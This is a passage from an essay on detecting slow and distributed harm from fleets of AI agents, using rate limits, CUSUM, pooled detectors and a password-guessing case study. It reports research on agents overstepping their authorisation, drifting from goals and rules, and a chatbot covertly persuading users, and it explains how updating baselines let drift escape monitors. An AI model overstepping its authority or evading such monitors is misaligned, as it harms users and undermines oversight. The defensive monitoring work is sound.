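A more modest defence of rate limits is that they slow the damage. An agent stuck in a loop, granting a $20 refund every second, would pay out about $1.7 million in a day. A limit of 100 refunds would stop it at $2,000 and give the operator time to find out what went wrong.

This is true, but the limit slows only agents that reach it. The retailer's agents stay below it at 43 refunds a day, so it gives people no extra time to intervene. Reid and colleagues suggest delays that would apply at any speed, such as a mandatory wait between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, or a clearance period in which people can intervene before a deal becomes final. The retailer could hold every refund for a day, but it would still lose the same amount of money a day later unless someone used that time to check the refunds.

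The check could take little work. About 7% of the retailer's refunds are now unjustified. If a reviewer compares 100 randomly chosen refunds with the intended returns policy, about seven will be wrong, and the chance that all 100 are right is less than one in a thousand. The retailer could find the fault on the first day, after losing about $600,000 instead of $54 million, or before paying anything if it holds refunds for a day. The reviewer can catch what the triggers miss by looking for harm rather than activity. Sampling works much less well when the harmful actions are rare, or when a reviewer can't recognise them one at a time.

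Rate limits can also help by keeping the work within what reviewers can handle. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the operator should slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or hire more reviewers. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Without these measures, tired reviewers may approve almost everything, which would make the delay for review useless.

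### Where the argument fails

The argument fails when harm requires high volume. *Rate Limit Hierarchy Collapse* describes an internal search service that can handle 50 requests a second. Requests below that rate do no damage, so a limit of 50 a second prevents overload however long the agents run. The post recommends placing the limit on the tool itself, where it applies to the combined traffic of all the agents. Refunds have no such safe rate, because even the first unjustified one costs $20.

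Tomašev and colleagues list several other harms that depend on volume, including agents that wear down the other side in a negotiation with endless offers and agents that poll a service rapidly. They suggest a very small tax on each interaction between agents, though they acknowledge drawbacks. Some slow failures also end in a burst of activity that a trigger can catch, like the one that crashed the OpenAI agents' software store.

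Per-agent triggers also find faults that totals hide. If one of the retailer's agents grants 60 extra refunds a day, the daily total rises from 400,000 to 400,060, and nobody will notice. A random sample of 100 refunds will almost certainly miss that agent too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* warns that averages can hide one bad agent and that a sample spread over many agents may contain too few cases from each. But the agent's own spike detector, set to a threshold of 58 refunds, raises an alarm the same day.

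Hard limits are also worth keeping because they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. *Agent Contracts* (2026) compares two ways to enforce a budget. An operator can tell the agent in its instructions how much it has left, but the agent may ignore this. Alternatively, a separate program can track consumption after each action and halt the agent when it exceeds the budget. The program can't stop a single call halfway, so the total may end up slightly over the limit.

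*Norms at a Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic premise. It argues that nobody can certify that an agent has good values, and that good agents don't by themselves make a system of many agents safe. Constraints that must always hold therefore belong at interfaces and resource boundaries, where people can verify them independently of the agents. A cap of 100 refunds holds whether an agent has misread the policy, become stuck in a loop or started working for a fraudster. Under the cap, the fraudster would need more agents or more days to steal the same amount, and would leave more records for an investigator to compare.

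## Harm that builds up over time

A small fault can do a lot of harm if it lasts for months. It may stay the same size, like the retailer's three unjustified refunds per agent per day, or it may grow through drift, a gradual change in behaviour or outcomes made of steps too small to stand out. A detector that looks for change can catch a growing fault but may miss one that was there from the start.

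### What can drift

An agent's goals can drift. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between agents and their users, finds accumulated drift in behaviour in 56 of 695 cases. In one of them, an Anthropic Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to cut prices and hand out goods, and it gradually drifted from its goal of making a profit. It set prices to zero, bought a live fish and went broke.

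An agent's working habits can drift too, including which tools it uses and how much data it collects. The same taxonomy describes permissions that stay in force after the conditions for them have changed. An agent given access to a mailbox for one task might still be reading it months later.

Many agents also keep notes that they or other agents read later, so a mistake can outlast the task that produced it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift in agents with long-term memory as unfolding over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. Undoing the original mistake may not remove its effects. In a pilot experiment for *Layered Mutability* (2026), reversing the edits made to agents left their answers about as far from those of unedited agents as before. The pilot can't show that memory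 was the cause, since the edits also changed the length of the text the agents were working from.

Harm can build up through changes to an agent's environment, even if the agent itself stays the same. If a coding agent leaves a workaround in a company's software, later agents may treat it as the house style and copy it. After a year the workaround could be in hundreds of files, even though every agent did what a new programmer might have done.

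Finally, human reviewers can become less attentive. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, draw on interviews with 14 experts in fields such as AI security and digital investigation. They report that as agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. This is expert judgement, and the study did not measure the decline.

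An agent's record can look better when its reviewers become less attentive. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors a month and its reviewers catch 90. A year later it still makes 100, but they catch only 50. Recorded errors have fallen by 44%, while missed errors have risen from 10 to 50 a month.

### How much agents drift

In an early test of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent a goal, such as maximising profit, then sent it news stories and emails that favoured a conflicting goal, such as cutting emissions. The messages never directly told the agent to change its goal. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without the messages, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

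When the instructions only stated a profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More forceful instructions reduced the drift considerably. In the hardest setting, the best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

Newer models did much better on a version of the same test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini, the oldest they tried. But they then had newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 steps, with its drifting decisions still in the record. Several of the newer models continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. An operator who replaces a drifting agent with a better one may therefore need to replace its history as well.

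Some coding agents drifted from their instructions within a dozen tasks. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave agents a rule and put comments in the code that argued against it. One rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but broke the rule more often as the tasks went on, and by the ninth task broke it in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in one run out of ten.

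Researchers also use the word "drift" for lapses that appear almost at once. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in about 25,000 runs on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email can rely on the contact record in front of it or search a manager's mailbox for more. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data early. Because the tasks were designed to tempt the agent, these figures don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

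In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similarly early change in how models talk. They copied long, real coding sessions at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A model in a fresh conversation tends to reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session it may pick Python. When they compared 23 models on one session, 17 moved at least 0.3 points from their usual manner on a scale from 0 to 3. The change was often there at the first point measured and didn't grow steadily afterwards, and one short reminder usually reversed it.

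Drift may also level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared three fairly small open models with a stronger reference model at each turn of a conversation. The difference settled around a stable level, and reminding the models of the user's goal reduced it. The conversations lasted only about ten turns, so they are weak evidence about agents that run for months.

Projections of much worse decline are based on weaker evidence. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that drift would cut the task success rate by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%, using a simulation of how agents might behave rather than measurements of real agents.

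In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran real models for much longer. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same rules against theft, violence and arson. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes. In the town run by Gemini 3 Flash, crimes accumulated at a nearly constant rate throughout, while in a town with several different models they rose quickly and then levelled off. The differences were visible within the first week.

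In the Gemini town, the total number of crimes kept growing while the daily rate hardly changed, so a detector that used the first week as its baseline would probably have raised no alarm in the second. The early lapses that Cao and colleagues found could cause the same problem in a real deployment. If an agent collects too much data from its first day onward, the operator's baseline for normal behaviour will include the fault.

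None of these experiments covers months of work, and the models in them are no longer the latest. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds no general, tested theory of how they degrade. Some failures have warning signs that come in bursts, and some agents either stay coherent or lose coherence altogether, with little in between. The evidence supports watching for gradual decline, but not assuming that every agent will fail that way.

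### Why an updating baseline hides drift

Suppose an operator records each day the share of tasks in which an agent opens customer files it doesn't need. The share rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day. Each day, a detector compares the new value with its baseline, then moves the baseline 10% of the way towards that value.

The gap between the measure and its baseline grows at first, but a larger gap also moves the baseline further. If today's gap is *g*, tomorrow's is 0.9*g* + 0.05. The gap levels off at *g* = 0.5, where the baseline moves 10% of 0.5, or 0.05, every day, as fast as the measure itself. Leaving random variation aside, the gap stays far below an alarm threshold of 3, even though the measure has risen by 10 standard deviations after 200 days.

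With a fixed baseline, the measure would have reached the threshold on day 60. The operator could also compare the moving baseline with an old copy. By day 200 the baseline has risen by about 9.5 standard deviations, which is easy to see on a chart.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated agents that learn from one another about a changing world. A monitor with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms about agents that were only learning new facts. An updating baseline avoided most of these false alarms, but it also absorbed lasting changes that the operator would want to know about. Helm and colleagues suspect that no monitor can fully escape this trade-off, though they haven't proved it.

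*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites work in which monitors that update their baselines detected goal drift, safety violations and sudden rises in cost sooner than static thresholds did.

One sensible compromise is to decide separately for each measure whether to update the baseline. The retailer has good reason to update its baseline for the number of refunds, because customers' habits change. It has much less reason to update its baseline for the share of refunds that break the returns policy, because unjustified refunds are no more acceptable when they are common.

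### Adding up small deviations

Even with a fixed baseline, a detector that checks each reading separately ignores the evidence from earlier ones. Ten slightly high readings in a row are much more suspicious than one, but none of them may cross the threshold. CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up these small deviations. E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and factories have long used it to check quality. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes its use to catch gradual declines in medical AI.

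The method begins by converting each reading into *y*, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the baseline. It then updates a running sum *C*:

*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*)

The detector subtracts the allowance *k* every time so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. Operators usually set *k* to half the shift they want to catch. If the sum would fall below zero, it restarts from zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out later trouble. The detector raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. A second sum works the same way for readings that are too low.

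Lawson's textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* has an example with fifteen observations, a baseline of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The first seven observations come from a process with a mean of 50, and the last eight from one with a mean of about 56.5. The example uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Observation | Value | *y* (standard deviations above 50) | Running sum *C* |
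|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |
| 13 | 60.2 | 2.04 | 7.46 |
| 14 | 56.8 | 1.35 | 8.31 |
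| 15 | 55.9 | 1.19 | 9.00 |

The first value is low, so the sum stays at zero. The second adds 1.24 − 0.5 = 0.74. The fourth is the highest of the fifteen, but it comes before the change, and the next few ordinary values bring the sum back down almost to zero. From the eighth observation on, every value exceeds the allowance, so the sum keeps rising. It is just below the threshold at the eleventh observation and crosses it at the twelfth, the fifth since the change. A three-sigma chart, which applies the usual threshold of three standard deviations to each value, raises no alarm here.

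The sum also gives an estimate of the new level, which in this example is 55.2, a little below the true figure. The estimate is low partly because the sum had been above zero since the second observation, so the calculation includes six values from before the change.

### How soon an alarm comes

Lawson also gives average run lengths, in observations, for several kinds of chart. A shift of zero means nothing has changed, so the zero row shows the average time between false alarms.

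| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | Exponentially weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma chart, with fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower for a shift of three standard deviations, because the sum usually needs more than one large reading to reach its threshold. Operators therefore often run both, using the three-sigma chart to catch sudden jumps and CUSUM to catch small, lasting changes. Running both produces more false alarms than running either alone.

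The retailer's fault is a shift of half a standard deviation, so each agent would lose an average of about $9,300 before a three-sigma chart raised an alarm and about $2,300 before CUSUM did. Tuning CUSUM for such a small shift, with *k* at 0.25 and *h* at about 8, would shorten the average delay further, to roughly 29 days.

Even with CUSUM, false alarms add up across many agents. At one false alarm per agent every 465 days, 10,000 agents would produce about 22 a day.

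The last column of the table is for an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a running average that gives recent readings more weight. In the version shown, each new value is 20% of the latest reading plus 80% of the previous average. The chart raises an alarm when the average moves too far from a fixed baseline. In Lawson's example, this happens at the tenth observation, two observations earlier than with CUSUM.

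The updating baseline that hid 200 days of drift is also an exponentially weighted average, with a weight of 10%. But an EWMA chart compares the average with a fixed point, so drift shows up as the average moves away from it. The updating detector compares each new reading with the average. Because that average follows the readings, slow drift produces only a small difference.

CUSUM can also track human reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the review queue, which gives the operator a number to chart. Suppose the operator plants 20 errors a week and the reviewers normally catch 18. If their catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, they will catch 16 on average, a drop of about 1.5 standard deviations. A CUSUM on the weekly count would raise an alarm after about six weeks on average, even if the agent's official error figures were improving.

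### Stale baselines and dependent readings

A fixed baseline goes out of date when the operator updates the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that changes can also come from the tools, the documents the model retrieves, user feedback, or refusal policies. After each planned change, the operator may need to measure normal behaviour again. The report on military systems suggests running an agent through the same scenarios repeatedly to learn how much its behaviour normally varies.

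But a new baseline can include a fault introduced by the update. It would be safer to run the old and new versions on the same tasks and have someone explain any difference before accepting the new figures as normal. Lawson describes another precaution, starting the sum at half its threshold instead of zero after a process restarts. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, at one every 430 observations instead of 465.

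The average run lengths also assume that readings are independent, but an agent's readings often aren't. A difficult project can raise an agent's error count for a week, and a mistake in its memory can affect every task that follows. If the correlation between readings is 0.5 at one day apart and halves with each further day, the standard deviation of a long sum is about 1.7 times what it would be with independent readings. CUSUM would then raise false alarms much more often than the table shows. Operators can reduce the problem by setting the threshold from the agent's own past data, or by taking readings further apart.

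### When the judge drifts

Many operators have another AI model score the agent's work. If its provider updates that model without notice, the scores can fall even though the agent's work hasn't changed, and the operator may look for a fault that doesn't exist.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a fixed set of examples that people have already scored and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The agent cannot affect these examples, so if the judge's scores on them change, the judge itself must have changed.

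Li tests for such a change with a betting scheme. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long the betting lasts. The operator can therefore check the winnings after every score without adding to the overall risk of a false alarm.

A common alternative is to run a standard significance test on recent scores every time a new score arrives. Each test has a 5% risk of error, and the risks add up. In Li's experiments, this method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Li's own method identified a change of judge model in all 60 runs. When the judge's instructions became stricter, it identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

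Li also found that a monitor of the overall score never detected a fall in quality on only one topic, even when the more reliable of two judges checked 30% of the items. Monitoring each topic separately revealed the fall. But an operator still has to decide which qualities to score. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that measures chosen in advance may not match the direction in which a system drifts. For example, a judge that scores only politeness won't detect that an agent has become careless with money, even if the judge's standards stay perfectly stable.

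### Change is not always harm

In the coding experiments by Saebo and colleagues, agents were much more likely to abandon a rule that conflicted with security or privacy than one that supported them. Some users would welcome an agent that refuses to write passwords into its code, but it would still be disobeying an explicit instruction. The chattier manner that Ding and colleagues measured is harder to call a harm. In their tests, models deep in a session made more accurate tool calls when they continued the same task, probably because they still had the relevant context, but they were worse at keeping to a required format in plain conversation.

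A CUSUM alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. The retailer could start by comparing a sample of recent refunds with the returns policy, which would quickly distinguish a fault in the agent from a bad batch of shoes. Halting the agent automatically makes more sense when CUSUM tracks a harm directly, such as money sent to the wrong account.

### Trials on AI agents

Published tests of these detectors on AI agents mostly use recordings and simulations. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) ran CUSUM on 20 recorded coding sessions, adding to the sum whenever an action produced an error. Modgil compared it with a monitor whose score rose with each error and otherwise halved every 150 seconds.

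The fading monitor's score depended heavily on the agent's pace. With no delay between actions, the score crossed the alarm threshold in all 20 sessions and then stayed above it almost continuously. With a minute or more between actions, it never crossed the threshold, even though the agent had made exactly the same errors. CUSUM raised identical alarms at every pace because it counts actions instead of seconds. This is an important advantage when one agent acts every second or two and another waits minutes for human approval. However, none of the triggers that Modgil tested, including CUSUM, reliably matched the moments when human annotators thought someone should step in.

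Short deployments are even harder to monitor, because a detector needs time to gather evidence. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replays recordings from AgentDojo, a test of how agents handle malicious instructions hidden in their data. One monitor raised an alarm in 31 of 48 four-task sequences, after an average of 2.7 tasks, and the other 17 ended before it raised one. The paper concludes that short deployments also need runtime checks and limits on what agents can access. An agent that handles only four tasks may never produce enough evidence by itself, but a thousand copies would together produce 4,000 tasks to examine.

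## Harm spread thinly over many agents

Pooling readings from many agents can reveal a shift too small to see in any one of them. Pooling works best when the agents' normal fluctuations are unrelated to each other. The right way to combine the readings depends on how many agents have the fault.

### How pooling works

Suppose an operator measures the same quantity for each of *N* agents, such as refunds per day, and each agent's readings have a standard deviation of σ. A fault then raises every agent's mean by δ standard deviations. If the agents vary independently, high readings from some partly cancel low readings from others, so the standard deviation of their average is only σ/√*N*. The fault still raises the average by the full δσ. Measured in standard deviations of the average, the shift is

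δσ ÷ (σ/√*N*) = δ√*N*

With 400 agents and a shift of 0.15 in each, the standardized average shifts by 0.15 × √400 = 3, so on a typical day it is right at the usual alarm threshold. A detector on a single agent is unlikely to find such a shift, because the CUSUM in the previous section subtracts an allowance of 0.5 from every reading, more than three times the shift.

The fault at the retailer shifts each of 10,000 agents by 0.5, so by the same formula it should stand out by 50 standard deviations. But the formula holds only if the agents vary independently, which they don't when a holiday raises refunds for thousands of them at once.

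### What the agents have in common

The correlation ρ between two agents' readings is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. If every pair of agents has the same correlation, the variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) is

σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*

With 400 agents and a correlation of only 0.01, the term in brackets is 1 + 399 × 0.01 = 4.99. The variance is therefore about five times what it would be if the agents were independent, and the signal falls from 3 standard deviations to about 1.3.

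| Correlation between agents | Signal from 400 agents, each shifted by 0.15 | Signal from the retailer's 10,000 agents, each shifted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Adding agents does little to strengthen the signal once the shared variation dominates. However large *N* gets, the signal can't exceed δ/√ρ, which is 1.5 for a shift δ of 0.15 and a correlation ρ of 0.01. At that correlation, 400 agents provide about as much information as 80 independent ones, and a million provide about as much as 100.

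A correlation of 0.01 between agents could arise if shared causes explained just 1% of the variation in each agent's readings. Agents built on one model probably have more in common than that, since they tend to misread the same odd request in the same way, and an update to the model changes all of them on the same day. An extreme case is the chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

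One remedy is to pool over time as well. If the agents' shared fluctuations are independent from day to day, the operator can run CUSUM on the daily average of the 400 agents. By the figures in the previous section, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would then raise an alarm in four to ten days.

A comparison group is often better. Suppose the retailer had given the rewritten returns policy to only half of its agents, chosen at random. A holiday would raise refunds in both halves, so its effect would cancel out when the two were compared. With a correlation of 0.01, the fault would shift the difference between the halves by about 25 standard deviations, compared with 5 for the overall average. But any fault that both halves share, such as a flaw in the underlying model, would cancel out too.

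### The sum and the maximum

An average, or equivalently a sum, works well for detecting a small shift in every agent. But, like the retailer's daily total, it can hide one bad agent. If one agent in 10,000 is 6 standard deviations above normal, the sum rises by only 0.06 of its own standard deviation.

The maximum, the single highest reading, is good at detecting a large change in one agent but poor at detecting a small change across all of them. Among 10,000 independent agents with nothing wrong, the highest reading exceeds 4.4 standard deviations only about one time in 20, so an agent at 6 stands out. But if all 10,000 agents shift by 0.05 standard deviations, the highest reading hardly changes, while the sum rises by 5 of its own standard deviations. Using a separate spike detector for each agent, all with the same threshold, amounts to testing the maximum.

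A test on the sum of all agents' readings and a test on the highest single reading can both miss a moderate shift in a moderate number of agents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents each rise by 2 standard deviations. The sum rises by 200 single-agent standard deviations. If the agents vary independently, the sum's own standard deviation is 100 of these units, so it rises by only 2 of its own standard deviations, which is below the usual threshold. The highest reading exceeds its threshold of 4.4 standard deviations only a little more than half the time.

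### Counting the moderately high readings

A method called higher criticism was designed for this middle ground. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) traces the idea to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

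Tukey's test compares the share of significant results with the share that chance would produce:

√*n* × (share significant − α) ÷ √(α(1 − α))

Here *n* is the number of tests and α is the significance level. A score of 2 or more suggests that at least some of the tests reflect a real effect. The psychologist's score is about −0.4. Donoho and Jin's version tries many significance levels and keeps the highest score, so the user doesn't have to know in advance how common or how large the shifts are. Searching over many levels requires a higher alarm threshold.

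To detect the 100 shifted agents, one could count all readings above 3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce about 13.5 of these, and the fault raises the count to about 29, which gives a score of 4.3. Counting readings above 2 standard deviations, where the shifted agents are centred, gives a score of only 3.2 because so many ordinary agents also exceed that level. Donoho and Jin found that the best threshold for fairly small shifts is about twice the size of the shift.

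Their theory also shows roughly where each method works. The sum works only when more than about √*n* of the *n* agents are affected, or 100 out of 10,000. When fewer than about the fourth root of *n* are affected, or 10 out of 10,000, the maximum does as well as any method can. Higher criticism is most useful in between. These limits hold for very large *n*, so they are only a guide.

The retailer's daily alarm count can serve as a simple version of this test. The fault raised the count from about 27 to about 64. That gives a score of about 7, which is far beyond chance if the agents are independent. The sum would give a score of 50 because every agent has this fault.

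### How the number of affected agents changes the delay

Higher criticism tests one batch of readings. For readings that keep arriving, Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, developed a rule that assumes only a fraction *p*₀ of the data streams has changed. The rule scores how strongly each stream's recent readings suggest a rise, then adds up the scores after heavily discounting the weak ones, which are probably noise. With *p*₀ at 0.1, a stream whose recent readings are together 4 standard deviations too high counts about 90 times as much as one that is 1 standard deviation too high. Without the discount, it would count 16 times as much.

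Xie and Siegmund simulated 100 streams, some of which rose by one standard deviation. They set each detection rule to raise a false alarm about once in 5,000 observations. The table gives the average number of observations before each rule detected the change.

| Streams affected, out of 100 | Maximum | Sum of scores | Discounted sum (*p*₀ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 52.3 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
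| 5 | 15.5 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The discounted sum always performs close to the best rule, so it is a good default for an operator who doesn't know how many agents a fault might affect. Setting *p*₀ too high tends to hurt performance less than setting it too low. For larger populations, Xie and Siegmund suggest running two versions together, one with a low *p*₀ and one with a high *p*₀.

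*Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) extends the method to streams that get worse gradually, which covers harm that is both slow and distributed. All of these methods assume independent streams, so an operator whose agents share a model would need to remove the shared variation first, or set the thresholds from past data.

### Password guessing at a national laboratory

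The best precedent for this kind of monitoring comes from network security. Attackers often try to log in to computers by guessing passwords, and many servers block any address that fails too often. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, October 2008) described guesses that came from many addresses at once. One system received 216 login attempts from 138 addresses in 32 hours. The attacking machines went through usernames in alphabetical order, almost perfectly synchronised. A university saw the same pattern at the same time, and 98 of the 184 addresses attacking it also appeared in the first system's logs.

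Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked for such attacks in records from 2005 to 2012 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which has about 4,000 employees and visitors. The records covered almost 13 million attempts to log in to 2,243 servers over SSH, a standard way to use a computer remotely. Javed and Paxson studied the attempts that used passwords, about 500 on a typical day.

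Javed and Paxson began with a rate-based trigger for each remote machine. It flagged any machine that failed to log in to one server 20 or more times within an hour without a success, because legitimate users who eventually got in rarely failed more than 10 times first. The trigger caught 7,476 machines, which averaged 383 attempts each. Javed and Paxson then removed these machines from the data and looked for attacks in what was left.

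They then ignored individual machines and counted failures across the whole site, in batches of 100 consecutive login attempts. Batches of equal size are easier to compare than hours, which can contain very different numbers of attempts. Twenty-five failures in 50 attempts are much more suspicious than two in four, although the failure rate is the same. Batches also fill up faster during a heavy attack, so the detector reacts sooner.

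To set a threshold, they needed to know how often legitimate users fail. They removed machines that had never logged in successfully, along with automated logins that could distort the figures. In the data from 2005 to 2008, an average of 7 logins in 100 failed, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If each login failed independently with a 7% chance, the standard deviation would be only 2.55.

Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of a failed login varies from batch to batch. It varies because some people are more careless than others, and somebody who has forgotten a password will probably fail again. The extra variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.018 between logins in the same batch, by the formula for pooled agents. Even this small correlation nearly triples the variance, so a detector that ignored it would mistake many batches of ordinary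 failures for attacks.

The change detector was a CUSUM tuned to find 10 extra failures per 100 logins, which would take about five batches, or one day. The model predicted one false alarm every 3,720 batches. Javed and Paxson give this as two a year, but at five batches a day it is about one every two years, or four in the whole period. When they ran the detector on the cleaned data, it raised 12 alarms. The extra alarms probably occurred because some periods of high failure rates lasted several batches, or because the normal failure rate changed over the years.

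### From an alarm to the participants

An alarm on a site-wide count doesn't identify who is responsible. Javed and Paxson first checked whether each alarm would remain without the machine that had the most failures. About three quarters would not, so they set those alarms aside as the work of a single attacker.

For the rest, they tried to separate attackers from legitimate users who failed at the same time. They excluded any pair of machine and username that had logged in before. They also excluded any failed username that was one character away from one that had worked from the same machine, since that was probably a typing error. Among the remaining machines, they looked by hand for groups that tried the same servers or the same usernames.

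This left 99 alarms, of which nine were false. Of the 90 real ones, 62 involved machines that attacked a common set of servers, and 25 involved machines that all tried the username "root". The method identified 9,306 attacking machines and wrongly flagged 37 harmless ones, or about one in 250. Javed and Paxson grouped the alarms into 35 campaigns, some of which lasted for weeks. Two campaigns broke in, including one that the laboratory had apparently never noticed.

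These low error rates measure only false accusations. Nobody had a complete list of the real attacks, so the share the detector missed is unknown.

Every attack Javed and Paxson found would have escaped the per-machine rule, partly because they had already removed every machine that broke it. Many of the attacking machines were also busy overall and looked quiet only because they spread their attempts over many servers. In one campaign, two machines averaged more than 20,000 attempts an hour. Javed and Paxson acknowledge that counting each machine's failures across the whole network would have caught a large fraction of the campaigns.

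That count would also have missed at least three campaigns. In one, 1,734 machines averaged fewer than six login attempts an hour each. In another, 88 machines made about nine attempts an hour and tried six usernames, all belonging to real users at the laboratory. None of the four other sites that Javed and Paxson checked had any record of that campaign, so it was probably aimed at the laboratory alone.

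An operator of AI agents could copy much of this design, perhaps by counting denied access requests per 100 tool calls across all its agents. Counting for each agent across all its tools should come first, because it is simpler and would have found most of the laboratory's attackers. The search for participants may be harder to copy because it relies on attackers sharing a target. It would help little with unplanned harm, as in the case of the irrigation pumps.

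### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Many thinly spread harms leave no record as easy to count as a failed login, so an observer has to measure their effect on people. A recent experiment shows how difficult that can be.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot similar to the popular commercial ones and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 1,422 of 3,160 people to spend eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction.

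Each remark was benign on its own, since many chatbots might mention basic income when someone asks about jobs and automation. Any harm would come from all the remarks together.

The hidden instruction moved opinion by a total of only 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale. On a yes/no version of one question, the shift was about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on that question could have been zero. Some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which moved their opinion by 21 points.

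One reason is that few people heard much of the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

The effects of the remarks also didn't seem to accumulate. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for such remarks had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect either. So it would be a mistake to estimate the harm of many small nudges by multiplying the harm of one.

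The experiment covered one fairly obscure issue and one restrained instruction. A determined company could give a stronger one, although Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people's views are more settled. If the estimate of 1 point is right, the same instruction in a chatbot with ten million users would change the answers of about 100,000 people. Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

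### How many people it takes to detect one point

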